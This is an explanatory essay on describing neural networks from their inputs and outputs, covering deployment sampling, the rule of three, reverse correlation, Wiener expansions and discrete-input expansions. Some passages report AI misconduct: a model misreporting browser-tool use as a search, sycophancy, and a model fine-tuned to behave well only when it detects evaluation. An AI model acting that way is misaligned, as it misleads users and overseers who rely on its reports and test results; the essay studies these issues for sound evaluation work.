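# Black-box characterisation of neural networks: from white noise to deployment-like inputs

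## What it means to describe a network from its inputs and outputs

Black-box characterisation is the study of a neural network through its inputs and outputs alone. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The investigator submits inputs, records the outputs and summarises how they are related, without reading the weights. Control engineers call this system identification and apply it to amplifiers and aircraft wings. Neurophysiologists do it with nerve cells, and companies that build chat models do it before a release. The summary depends on which inputs the investigator chose, so it is an open question whether it can faithfully describe what a network does in terms that matter to its users. The question is hardest for networks whose inputs are words.

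### The terms

Two systems will serve as examples. One is an image classifier, which takes a photograph as a grid of pixel values and returns a label such as "wolf". The other is a chat model, which takes a conversation and returns the next reply.

Black-box access means being able to submit inputs and read outputs without seeing the weights, the gradients (the slopes used to adjust each weight during training) or the internal activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes). Someone who uploads pictures to a web service and reads the labels has black-box access to a classifier, and someone who types prompts into ChatGPT has black-box access to a chat model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of how outsiders might audit AI systems, compares this kind of access to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient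 for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for partial views of the interior and includes the probabilities behind a model's answers among them, so a classifier that returns a score for every label reveals more than a strict black box would.

An input distribution is the rule by which the investigator draws probe inputs, and it determines how likely each possible input is. For a classifier, the rule might be "pick one photograph at random from this collection". For a chat model, it might be "pick one request at random from this list of 520 harmful requests". The deployment distribution consists of the inputs a model receives from its users, with their real frequencies. For a classifier in a phone app, many of these might be poorly lit photographs of pets, while a chat model receives homework, code and half-finished emails.

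White noise draws each component of the input independently, so it favours no pattern. For the classifier, each pixel gets a random brightness, and the result looks like the screen of an untuned television. A chat model's input is a string of tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed list. The nearest equivalent to white noise is random text, in which each token is drawn from the list independently of its neighbours. Pixels and tokens differ in that a pixel can become slightly brighter, whereas a token such as "not" can only be replaced by a different token.

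High-level behaviour is a pattern that one can state in ordinary terms. For example, a classifier might label any animal on snow a wolf, or a chat model might refuse a request or misreport what a tool returned. Faithfulness measures how well a description predicts the model's own outputs, right or wrong, on a stated input distribution. "It labels any animal on snow a wolf" is therefore a faithful description if the classifier really makes that mistake. The same description may predict nearly every label on holiday photographs but very few on cartoons. Likewise, "it refuses questions about drug doses" may predict a chat model's replies to blunt questions but fail when the user claims to be a nurse.

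### Three aims that need different probes

People probe networks for at least three reasons, and treating these as one causes a good deal of confusion. They may want to describe the function the network computes, meaning how its output changes with its input, including for inputs nobody would ever send. They may want to predict how often some behaviour will occur in use. Or they may want to find behaviours that nobody thought to look for.

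How often a model misbehaves in deployment depends on both its behaviour on each input and how often each input occurs. Let f(x) be the chance that the model misbehaves on input x, and P(x) the frequency of x in deployment. The deployment rate is the sum of P(x)·f(x) over all inputs. By testing a set of difficult prompts, an investigator learns something about f on those prompts but nothing about P. If a model fails on 20% of the prompts, the test score is the same however common such prompts are in deployment, but their contribution to the deployment rate varies. They add 0.2 percentage points if they make up one conversation in a hundred, and 0.002 if they make up one in ten thousand.

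This is close to what AI companies do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI test set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Such a set is useful for stress-testing because it concentrates on cases where failure is likely, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how often failures occur in deployment. It also does little to reveal new kinds of misbehaviour, since building an evaluation for one requires knowing what harm to measure (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

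A representative sample of real conversations has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The share of bad replies in the sample directly estimates their rate, which is why OpenAI now uses each new model to regenerate replies in past user conversations before releasing it. The sample can also reveal unexpected behaviours if they are common enough and somebody notices them. Williams and colleagues therefore say that representative sampling turns the problem of coverage into one of sample size and auditing. They discuss "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. A test author is unlikely to have written a test for this in advance. But real inputs are poorly suited to describing the function. For example, if nearly every wolf in the photographs stands on snow, sampling more of them won't show whether the label depends on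 the wolf or the snow.

The components of white noise are uncorrelated, so under suitable conditions averages over noise recover how much each component of the input matters. White noise is useless for estimating how often a behaviour will occur in deployment, because users do not send noise. It is also nearly useless for discovering behaviours that depend on particular text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular five-token phrase would appear at a given position about once in 3 × 10²³ random draws.

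### Why a summary belongs to its inputs

Neural networks are nonlinear by construction, which makes it hard to predict their outputs for inputs far from those measured. Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) illustrates it with a two-input system. If the system is linear, its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the outputs lie on a flat plane that a few measured points fix everywhere. If it is nonlinear, the outputs lie on a surface that can have any shape, and measurements in one region don't determine its shape elsewhere. Schoukens and Ljung therefore advise avoiding extrapolation "at all cost" unless physical insight supplies the missing shape.

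One can still fit a simple summary to a nonlinear system, but the best fit depends on the input distribution. For example, if y = x³ and x is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the least-squares line has slope 3σ². The slope is 3 when σ = 1, 12 when σ = 2 and 0.03 when σ = 0.1, so three experimenters could correctly report that the output responds strongly, very strongly or hardly at all to the input. The shape of the distribution also matters. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) fits lines to one fixed curve under Gaussian, uniform and sine-wave inputs and gets three different lines. The Gaussian inputs cluster near zero and give the most accurate of the three lines there, while the sine wave spends most of its time near its extremes and gives a line that fits well there but has larger errors in the middle.

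A richer summary than a straight line would fit the region it came from better, but applying it elsewhere would still be extrapolation. The same is true of summaries in words. "The model refuses to help with break-ins" is a fit to the requests somebody tried, and a rephrased request may lie in a part of the input space where the fit is bad. Engineers address this by testing across the whole domain of intended use, which is feasible for an amplifier. A chat model's domain is more or less everything people write, so it can only be sampled.

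### Why work from outside at all

Outside evaluators often have no choice but to describe a network from its inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often restrict them to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added, and give them days rather than weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this access depends on the developer's discretion.

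Size is another reason to describe a large model from its inputs and outputs. An investigator with all its weights has billions of numbers and no general method for learning from them about the model's refusals or lies. Casper and colleagues, who favour inside access, concede that thorough analysis of a network's internal computation has so far dealt with simple tasks, and that scaling it up is an open challenge.

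Some questions are best answered by studying a network's inputs and outputs. Two models with the same architecture or the same training data can behave very differently, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* concludes from this that an auditor needs at least to query the finished model.

*The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the best-known argument for deliberately studying language models through their inputs and outputs. Shlegeris notes that interpretability research, the study of networks' internals, is commonly described as neuroscience for machine-learning models. He observes that psychology is also a way to learn about minds, and argues that more people should try its counterpart on language models. He suggests that they write a lot of text with a model to learn its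 quirks and run small experiments, such as testing whether it correctly completes "Grass is green, egg yolk is", preferably on models of several sizes. He also suggests altering a text and watching how the predictions change, to see where the model relies on shallow cues, and looking for natural-looking passages that make it do something bizarre.

Shlegeris's argument for this is mostly practical. He was then working on the internals of GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers, and he thought it much easier to investigate a model's mechanism when one already has a behaviour worth explaining. He also expected the skill to help in building demonstrations of dangerous tendencies, and in finding inputs that lead a model to misbehave so that developers can train against them. In the comments under the essay he says that the questions he cares about are often small ones about the function,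 such as how much less reliably a model repeats a name that occurred 100 tokens ago than one that occurred 50 tokens ago. Another commenter, William_S, proposed checking whether an investigator has learned anything by having her predict what percentage of a model's replies to some prompt will have a given property, then drawing a large number of replies and counting. This is a test of faithfulness, and it is stricter than the tests most impressions of a model are put to.

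The main objection is that a network's behaviour on the inputs tested may not reveal its behaviour on others. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to cover, that the investigator's choice of inputs biases the result, and that without further assumptions a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything. They give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. A black-box investigator can only collect conversations in which the model did not pander. Showing from the internal activations that the model does not represent whether the user is liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence.

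The objection is strongest for a model that behaves differently when tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises it by defining two hypotheses about a model as equivalent under a test if they give every possible test result the same probability. No amount of data from that test can then distinguish them, even if they disagree about everything outside it. The paper uses the term evaluation awareness for the condition that a model's behaviour can depend on any signal that correlates with being tested. Under this condition, a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when tested can be equivalent. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, so that it complied when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly.

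A model deliberately built to have the defect shows that the defect is possible, but not how common it is. The theorem also concerns a very ambitious claim, that a model is aligned in every context. It does not rule out claims about how often a behaviour occurs on a stated distribution, provided that nothing distinguishes the probe inputs from real ones. That condition is demanding, and investigators have to check it. Shlegeris included behavioural study among the techniques for keeping AIs from being deceptive, but said he would not want to rely on it for the whole problem, which seems right.

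### What a clean sample proves

If a behaviour never occurs in N inputs drawn independently from some distribution, then with 95% confidence its true rate on that distribution is below about 3/N. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no occurrences is (1 − p)^N. This equals 0.05 when p is approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty such samples would show no occurrences. Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* it entered the medical literature in 1975.

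| Independent samples, no event | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 520 | about 0.6% |
| 2,100 | about 0.14% |
| 100,000 | about 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0003% |

The two smaller samples are the sizes of real test suites for harmful replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often such suites mislead. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand, the 520-prompt suite AdvBench will find no harmful replies 59% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to below 5%. The 100,000-sample bound matches the threshold of about 0.003% that Williams and colleagues set in advance when they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at or above that rate. At 0.003%, a service with ten million conversations a day would have 300 cases daily.

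*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) records no failures in 100,000 samples for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on several of its question templates. If the samples were independent, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is below three in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of "five nines" (99.999% reliability) would take 300,000 samples without a failure.

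The rule can also give a wrong bound, without any sign of error, when its conditions do not hold. First, it assumes independent draws. A thousand prompts run a hundred times each make 100,000 replies, but if each prompt either always or never triggers the behaviour, the investigator effectively has 1,000 samples and a bound of 0.3%. Second, it assumes that she would have recognised the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection was as well as how many patients took part. If a grader catches only half the cases, the bound doubles. Finally, the bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. A clean run on a list of harmful requests limits the failure rate on requests of that kind, but not in a long conversation that starts with a tax question.

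The sample sizes needed to observe rare events quickly become impractical. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of a million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of containing even one such failure.

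## Theory: what averages over white noise recover

White noise can show a good deal about the function a system computes, though not how often a behaviour occurs in use. For one class of systems, an investigator can find exactly which pattern the system responds to by averaging over random inputs, without knowing what form the response takes. This result is the basis of reverse correlation. Rajan and Bialek (2012), in *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses*, call it "a theorem, not a heuristic data analysis method". Enough data will give the right answer if the theorem's conditions hold, but otherwise the average need not correspond to anything in the system.

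### The filter-recovery theorem

Let x be the list of values a system receives, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small image. Suppose the system has one filter w, a fixed pattern of weights. It multiplies each pixel by the matching weight and adds up the products to get a single number, w·x. The response is some function g of that number. In a neuron, g might be zero up to a threshold and rise steeply after it. In a simplified image classifier, the response might be the score for "wolf", though in a real classifier that score depends on more than one filter.

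The investigator knows neither w nor g. She feeds in Gaussian white noise with mean zero and variance σ² per pixel. She then computes the response-weighted average E[x g(w·x)], where E means the average over all inputs.

This average points along w. Each input is the sum of a part along w and a remainder perpendicular to it. Gaussian white noise is equally dense in every direction, so for each input there is an equally likely one with the same part along w and the opposite remainder. Both have the same w·x and produce the same response, so their remainders cancel in the average.

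A short calculation gives the length. The Gaussian density p satisfies xᵢp(x) = −σ² ∂p/∂xᵢ. Putting this into the average and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to g, with the result

E[x g(w·x)] = σ² E[g′(w·x)] w.

The nonlinearity g affects the average only through its mean slope E[g′], a single number that can scale the average or reverse its sign but cannot move it off the line of w. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, trace the result to a 1952 theorem by Bussgang. De Boer and Kuyper brought the method into neuroscience in 1968, in work on hearing.

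The geometric argument does not use the slope of g, so it still holds when g has jumps, as Paninski (2003) points out in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*. For example, a unit that fires whenever w·x exceeds σ, with w of length one, fires on 16% of the noise images, and the mean of those images is about 1.5σ times w. Paninski also shows that with d pixels and N spikes, the angle between the estimate and w is roughly σ√((d − 1)/N) divided by the length of that mean. For this unit and a patch of 30 by 30 pixels, the error is about 11 degrees after 10,000 spikes and about one degree after a million.

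Once w is known, the investigator can find g by sorting the inputs by w·x and computing how often the unit fired in each range. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues do this by dividing the histogram of w·x for inputs that triggered a spike by the histogram for all inputs. In this special case, w and g describe the system completely, so a description obtained with noise should also predict the responses to photographs.

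Even in this case, white noise measures g over only a narrow range of w·x. With σ = 1, a noise image of 900 pixels has a length of about 30, but its w·x has a standard deviation of only 1 and hardly ever exceeds 5. A photograph with the same overall contrast that matched the filter perfectly would have w·x = 30, far outside the measured range.

### When a condition fails

The theorem requires inputs that are equally dense in every direction, a response that depends on a single direction, and a nonzero mean slope.

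White noise can easily violate the first condition, because among distributions with independent components, only the Gaussian is equally dense in every direction. Suppose that each of two pixels is +1 or −1 at random, and that the system responds whenever 2x₁ + x₂ is positive. It responds to (1, 1) and (1, −1), but not to (−1, 1) or (−1, −1). The average of the inputs that produced a response is (1, 0), although the true filter is (2, 1), and more data will not correct this. The description "it responds when the first pixel is positive" is correct for all four inputs, but it wrongly predicts a response to (0.2, −0.9). The error in the average shrinks when many pixels each carry a small share of the weight, because w·x is then nearly Gaussian.

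Paninski proves that for any input distribution without this symmetry, there is some g for which the average converges to a wrong direction, however much data the investigator collects. Ringach and Shapley describe a practical version of this problem. Some experimenters vary every pixel at every moment, while others flash small bars and leave most of the screen blank. A linear system gives the same average with both kinds of noise, but a nonlinear system may not.

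If the response depends on several filters, the average is a weighted mixture of them. Schwartz and colleagues simulate a unit that sums the squared positive outputs of several filters, and its average equals none of the filters. If a "wolf" score depended on one template for the animal's face and another for snow, reverse correlation would return a mixture of the two, and you could not tell from the picture that there were two templates.

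The response may also depend on something other than the present input. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, in *What causes a neuron to spike?*, study a simple model neuron that accumulates current, leaks some of it away, and resets to zero whenever it fires. The model's true filter is an exponential decay, but the white-noise average does not match it. Each reset erases the effect of earlier current, so the filter extends back only to the last spike, and the average mixes filters of different lengths. They recover the exponential only by restricting the analysis to spikes that follow at least 75 milliseconds of silence and separating the effect of the spike from the effect of the silence.

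### Responses that leave the average at zero

The mean slope is zero for any response that is the same for an input and its negative. For example, if f(x) = x², the response-weighted average is E[x³], which is zero because x and −x are equally likely and their cubes cancel. The average therefore fails to detect the dependence on x, even though x alone determines the output.

The dependence does show up in the variance. If one weights the inputs by the response, their variance is E[x⁴]/E[x²] = 3σ⁴/σ² = 3σ², three times the variance of the noise. In any direction that has no effect on the response, the variance remains σ². Spike-triggered covariance uses this difference. The investigator subtracts the covariance matrix of all inputs from that of the inputs that drew a spike, then looks for eigenvectors whose eigenvalues differ clearly from zero, which are the directions in which the spread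 has changed. A reduced spread can mark a direction in which large values of either sign suppress the response.

Schwartz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated cell that squares the outputs of two filters and adds them, a standard model of a complex cell. They presented 50,000 noise stimuli with 48 components each and recorded 4,298 spikes. The average had no visible structure. Two variances were well above the rest, and the corresponding directions spanned the same plane as the two filters. The method identifies only the plane, so the recovered directions may be rotated relative to the filters.

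Covariance analysis requires Gaussian inputs, which is a stricter condition than symmetry. In Gaussian white noise, the spread in directions perpendicular to w does not depend on w·x. This is not true of other symmetric distributions. If all inputs have the same length, for example, an input with a large w·x must have small components in the other directions, so the variance in those directions changes with w·x even if they have no effect on the response. Paninski reports that he and Schwartz found symmetric distributions for which the method converges on a direction perpendicular to the true one.

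Even with ideal inputs, the number of directions can be a misleading measure of complexity. Rajan and Bialek consider a model auditory neuron that responds to the power of a sound in one frequency band, whatever its exact timing. This behaviour is simple to describe, but the number of relevant directions that covariance analysis finds depends on how long the neuron smooths the power. Brief smoothing gives two directions, while longer smoothing gives many, which are time-shifted copies of a single filter. The analysis needs many filters to describe the neuron's insensitivity to small shifts in time. Rajan and Bialek instead search directly for one weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs.

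### Volterra and Wiener expansions

Polynomials are another way to go beyond a single filter. In 1887 Volterra proposed writing a system's output as a constant, plus a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a weighted sum of products of two inputs, then of three, and so on. The weights of each order form a kernel. The constant and the first kernel give a first-order description, and interactions between inputs first appear in the second kernel.

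A Volterra series looks like a Taylor series, but an investigator fits it to outputs over a range of inputs, whereas a Taylor series depends on derivatives at one point. Patrick Mineault's essay *Reverse correlation*, on the blog xcorr, gives the example of exp(−1/x²). All derivatives of this function are zero at x = 0, so its Taylor series there is zero everywhere, but polynomial regression still finds a good approximation.

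In 1958 Wiener rearranged the series so that its terms are uncorrelated with one another when the input is Gaussian noise. The investigator can therefore estimate them one at a time, subtracting what the lower orders explain from the output and correlating the remainder with products of inputs. Mineault describes the procedure as ordinary polynomial regression with shortcuts that work because the inputs are Gaussian. The shortcuts were valuable when computing was scarce. Because the terms are constructed for a particular input distribution, the kernels depend on that distribution as well as on the system.

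The function f(x) = x³ shows how. Its Volterra series has one term, x³. For Gaussian inputs with variance σ², its Wiener series has two:

x³ = 3σ²x + (x³ − 3σ²x).

The two parts are uncorrelated because E[x·x³] and 3σ²E[x²] both equal 3σ⁴. The first part is the least-squares line from the previous section, so the description includes a linear term even though x³ has none. The filter-recovery theorem gives the same slope, since the mean of g′ = 3x² is 3σ².

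An investigator cannot detect this from the quality of the fit, because the line explains 60% of the variance (9σ⁶ of 15σ⁶) at every σ. If the investigator fits the line at σ = 1 and applies it at x = 0.1, it will predict 0.3, when the true output is 0.001. The slope also depends on the shape of the input distribution. With the variance fixed at 1, it is 3 for Gaussian inputs, 1.8 for uniform inputs and 1 for inputs that are always +1 or −1.

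Adding more orders can in principle make the description as accurate as one likes, but the number of coefficients grows too fast for this to be practical. Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, calculate that a fifth-order kernel for 256 inputs has about 10¹² coefficients. Many are equal by symmetry, but that still leaves about 10¹⁰ to measure. They also warn that a Wiener series minimises only the average error over the noise. Even if that error is small, the prediction can differ drastically from the response to an input that white noise almost never produces, such as a photograph.

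Modern regression removes some of these limits. Franz and Schölkopf fit the whole polynomial without listing its coefficients, using a function that measures the similarity between pairs of inputs. The number of unknowns then equals the number of observations, and the inputs can come from any distribution, including natural ones. The fit still depends on which inputs the investigator used.

Schwartz and colleagues explain that a short polynomial allows any direction in the input space to matter but restricts the shape of the response, so even a simple saturating curve needs many terms. A model with a few filters allows almost any response shape but assumes that only a few directions matter.

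### Correlated inputs and whitening

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness. To see what this does to the average, take two Gaussian pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Their covariance matrix C is [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Let the system respond only to the first pixel, so that w = (1, 0). For correlated Gaussian inputs the theorem becomes

E[x g(w·x)] = E[g′] C w,

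and Cw is (1, 0.8). The second pixel receives four-fifths of the weight of the first, although changing it would have no effect on the response. It merely tends to be bright when the first pixel is bright, much as snow tends to be present when a wolf is.

The standard correction is whitening, which multiplies the average by the inverse of C. Here the inverse is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, and multiplying (1, 0.8) by it restores (1, 0). Whitening also amplifies sampling error. If the measured average were (1, 0.7) by chance, the corrected filter would be about (1.22, −0.28), and the second pixel would seem to suppress the response.

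For Gaussian inputs this only requires enough data, because pairwise correlations are the only kind of dependence they have. Natural inputs have other kinds, which whitening doesn't remove. Suppose the first pixel x₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second is x₂ = x₁² − 1, which is bright whenever the first is very bright or very dark. The two are uncorrelated. If the system responds whenever x₁ exceeds 1, the average of the inputs that draw a response points along (1, 1). The second pixel has variance 2, so whitening halves its weight and gives (1, 0.5), whereas the true filter is (1, 0). If the response were linear in x₁, the average weighted by response would point along the true filter even without whitening.

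*Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, by Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, derives the general form of this failure. When the input distribution departs slightly from a Gaussian, the average gains an extra term whose size depends on the departure and on how nonlinear the response is. The term vanishes if the response is linear. Otherwise, whitening the average by multiplying it by the inverse covariance does not remove the term.

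They also measured how much this matters by simulating a cell with one known filter and a sharp threshold and showing it patches of photographs. To exclude sampling error, they computed the average exactly, as if they had infinite data. The whitened average had an overlap of only 0.14 with the true filter, where 1 means that the two filters point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. An overlap of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. When they used Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the photographs, whitening recovered the filter, so the pairwise correlations did not cause the error.

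### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues propose a method that makes no assumption about the input distribution. It starts with a guess v for the filter and computes v·x for every input. This gives two histograms, one for all inputs and one for those that drew a spike. If v·x has no bearing on the response, the histograms are the same. The method measures how much they differ by

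I(v) = ∫ P(s | spike) log₂[P(s | spike)/P(s)] ds,

where s stands for the value of v·x. This is the information, in bits, that a spike carries about v·x. The method then searches for the v that makes I(v) as large as possible.

The search has the right target because the response depends on the input only through w·x. Projecting the input onto w, and no other direction, therefore preserves all the information that a spike carries, whatever the distribution of inputs. The investigator can measure the total information separately by presenting the same stimuli many times and recording how the firing rate varies. If the best single direction captures less than this total, and sampling error cannot explain the gap, she searches for two directions at once.

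On the simulated cell for which whitening had failed, the method reached an overlap of 0.92 with about 50,000 spikes. In another simulation, Sharpee and colleagues probed a model auditory neuron with recordings of English prose and of Russian prose. The spike-triggered averages differed between the two languages, and neither matched the true filter. The most informative directions for the two recordings agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the filter. One would want a description of a network to carry over in this way from one set of natural inputs to another. However, both model neurons were built to satisfy the assumption that only a few directions matter.

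The method takes more computation than an average, which needs only one pass through the data. The search can get stuck at a local maximum, so Sharpee and colleagues used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse guess to escape. They estimated that the shortfall in overlap is about D/(2N) for D inputs and N spikes. For patches of 900 pixels and 50,000 spikes that gives 0.009, but the shortfall in their simulation was 0.08. The formula is therefore a better guide to how the error falls with more data than to its size. Searching for two directions took much longer than searching for one, and they expected the method to be practical for at most about ten directions.

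The investigator also has to look for the right number of directions. If the response depends on two directions and the investigator looks for one, correlations among the inputs can bias the estimate towards directions that have no effect on the response. Strong correlations can also make a poor estimate look good. In a simulation with two filters, the best single direction captured about 60% of the information, but random directions often captured as much.

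### The same average in machine learning

Mineault's xcorr essay points out that the response-weighted average has reappeared in machine learning under other names. One example is evolution strategies, a family of methods for improving a system when the slope of its score f is unavailable. The optimiser adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the current settings μ, scores each altered version z, and averages (z − μ)f(z)/σ². Apart from the division by σ², this is reverse correlation. By the filter-recovery theorem, the result is the mean slope of f around μ.

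The other example is LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016 to explain individual decisions of a black-box model. It makes many variations of one input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, giving more weight to variations closer to the original input. LIME also reduces to reverse correlation if the simple model is linear, the weighting is Gaussian and complexity is not penalised. Mineault therefore regards the spike-triggered average as a simplified and only locally valid explanation of a neuron.

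A local explanation requires a neighbourhood, and the investigator chooses its size, shape and centre. For x³ with Gaussian noise around a centre c, the slope is 3(c² + σ²). With σ = 0.1, it is 0.03 around zero and 12.03 around 2. For x² the slope is 2c, so the dependence is undetectable around zero but measurable around any other centre. Physiologists shifted the centre in this way when they studied complex cells in 1978, keeping one line on the screen and measuring the effect of adding another. With an image classifier, the centre could be a plain grey square or a photograph of a wolf, and the noise could be faint or strong enough to hide the animal. These probes would produce different maps of which pixels matter, and each could be correct for its own neighbourhood.

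Many studies report that a neuron's filter differs between artificial and natural stimuli, and some attribute the difference to adaptation, meaning that the neuron adjusts to what it receives. Mineault objects that a fixed nonlinear function would produce the same result. As Sharpee and colleagues suggest, a change in the most informative direction is better evidence of adaptation, provided the investigator has searched for enough directions. An image classifier with fixed weights does not adapt. If two sets of probe images yield different filters, and sampling error is too small to explain the difference, the cause must be the classifier's nonlinearity combined with the choice of images.

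## Theory: what changes when inputs are words

The methods for images depend on adding pixel values and changing them by small amounts. Neither is possible with text, because an investigator can only replace, insert or delete tokens, so the Gaussian theorem doesn't apply. Discrete inputs have their own expansion, which shows exactly how the choice of inputs can hide the effect of a word as ordinary as "not".

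### What text lacks

When an experimenter brightens a pixel very slightly, the output of a smooth network changes almost in proportion. Text can't be changed so gradually, since no sentence is 1% of the way from "The food was good" to "The food was bad". Replacing "good" with "fine" may seem like a small step, but the experimenter still has to find out whether it changes the model's output only slightly.

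Tokens also have no meaningful average. Their numbers in the list are arbitrary labels, so if "cat" is number 300 and "law" is number 500, number 400 is not something in between. Recoding each position as 50,000 zeros and ones, with a one for the token that occurs there, gets around this. The average of all inputs that the model refused is then a table of how often each token occurred at each position. Such a table can be informative, but it can't be submitted as an input, because the first word of a text can't be 60% "how" and 40% "why".

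The main difficulty is the number of possible texts. If tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a given three-token phrase appears at a given position in one of every 1.25 × 10¹⁴ texts on average. If the phrase may start anywhere in a 100-token text, it still appears in only about one of every 1.3 × 10¹² texts. White-noise images almost never look like a wolf either, but each one overlaps slightly with a wolf template, and reverse correlation adds up these overlaps. A phrase may have no effect until it is complete, in which case partial matches in random text provide no signal to add up.

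### An expansion for discrete inputs

Suppose that an input has n features, each with the value +1 or −1. A feature might be whether a certain word is present. Any function of such inputs has an exact expansion,

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where S runs over all sets of features and χ_S(x) is the product of the features in S. This is the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function, which *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) sets out in this form. Each coefficient is an average over uniformly random inputs:

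f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)].

The formula works because xᵢ² is always 1. Multiplying χ_S by χ_T therefore cancels the features they share and leaves only those in one set but not the other. This product averages to zero unless S and T are the same set, so multiplying f by χ_S and averaging removes every term except the one for S.

This is the discrete counterpart of the Wiener expansion, and its terms are uncorrelated in the same way. It has no squares or cubes and at most 2ⁿ terms, whereas a Wiener series may need infinitely many. The first-order coefficient E[f(x)xᵢ] is component i of the response-weighted average.

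In the previous section, a system that responded whenever 2x₁ + x₂ was positive gave the average (1, 0), which was wrong for inputs such as (0.2, −0.9). If the features are words that are either present or absent, such inputs don't exist, and "it responds when the first word is present" is a complete description. With discrete inputs, first-order coefficients fail only when features interact.

The squared coefficients, leaving out the constant, add up to the variance of f, so one can say what share of the variance belongs to each order. Take a filter that outputs +1 if either of two words is present and −1 otherwise. This is the maximum of x₁ and x₂, an example that *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) also uses, and its expansion is

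½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

The three terms after the constant each contribute ¼ to the variance. A first-order description of this filter therefore captures two-thirds of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the rest.

If +1 and −1 are not equally likely, we replace each xᵢ with (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, where μᵢ is its mean and σᵢ its standard deviation. Products of these standardised features are again uncorrelated if the features are independent. A position that can hold any of V tokens needs V − 1 functions instead of one. Their coefficients together determine how far the average output moves from the overall mean when that position holds each token. The number of coefficients of order k is then the number of ways to choose k positions from n, multiplied by (V − 1)ᵏ.

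| Order | 100 features, each on or off | 20 positions, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 4,950 | 4.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

Even a first-order analysis takes millions of queries with a full vocabulary. Each token appears at a given position once in 50,000 draws on average, so seeing every token there about 100 times takes about five million queries. Studying pairs of tokens is impractical unless the investigator has a reason to look at particular pairs.

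Words in real text are not independent, so the terms are correlated and the investigator has to fit them jointly. The fit can then assign one word's effect to another that tends to occur with it, as it can with neighbouring pixels.

### The word "not"

Suppose a classifier labels sentences such as "The film was good" and "The film was not bad" as positive (+1) or negative (−1). Let x₁ be +1 for a good word and −1 for a bad one. Let x₂ be −1 if the sentence contains "not" and +1 otherwise. If the classifier handles negation correctly, its output is f = x₁x₂.

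Suppose the investigator makes all four combinations equally likely. The first-order coefficient on x₁ is E[x₁ · x₁x₂] = E[x₂] = 0, and the one on x₂ is E[x₁] = 0, even though the two words completely determine the verdict. All the variance is in the second-order term, whose coefficient is 1.

Now suppose that "not" occurs in only 10% of the sentences, independently of the quality word, as it might in a collection of reviews. The mean of x₂ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the coefficient on x₁ is 0.8. Its standard deviation is 0.6, and the expansion becomes

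f = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₁ · (x₂ − 0.8)/0.6.

The first-order description is now "good words make the verdict positive and bad words make it negative". It explains 64% of the variance and predicts 90% of the verdicts, but it is wrong on exactly the sentences that contain "not". The coefficient on "not" is zero, even though the word reverses the verdict in every sentence where it appears.

Natural inputs have thus produced a useful summary that hides an interaction. Its 90% may be enough for predicting verdicts on similar reviews, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know how the classifier treats complaints phrased as "not good". The first-order description from uniform inputs is useless for prediction, but its failure at least shows that something is missing.

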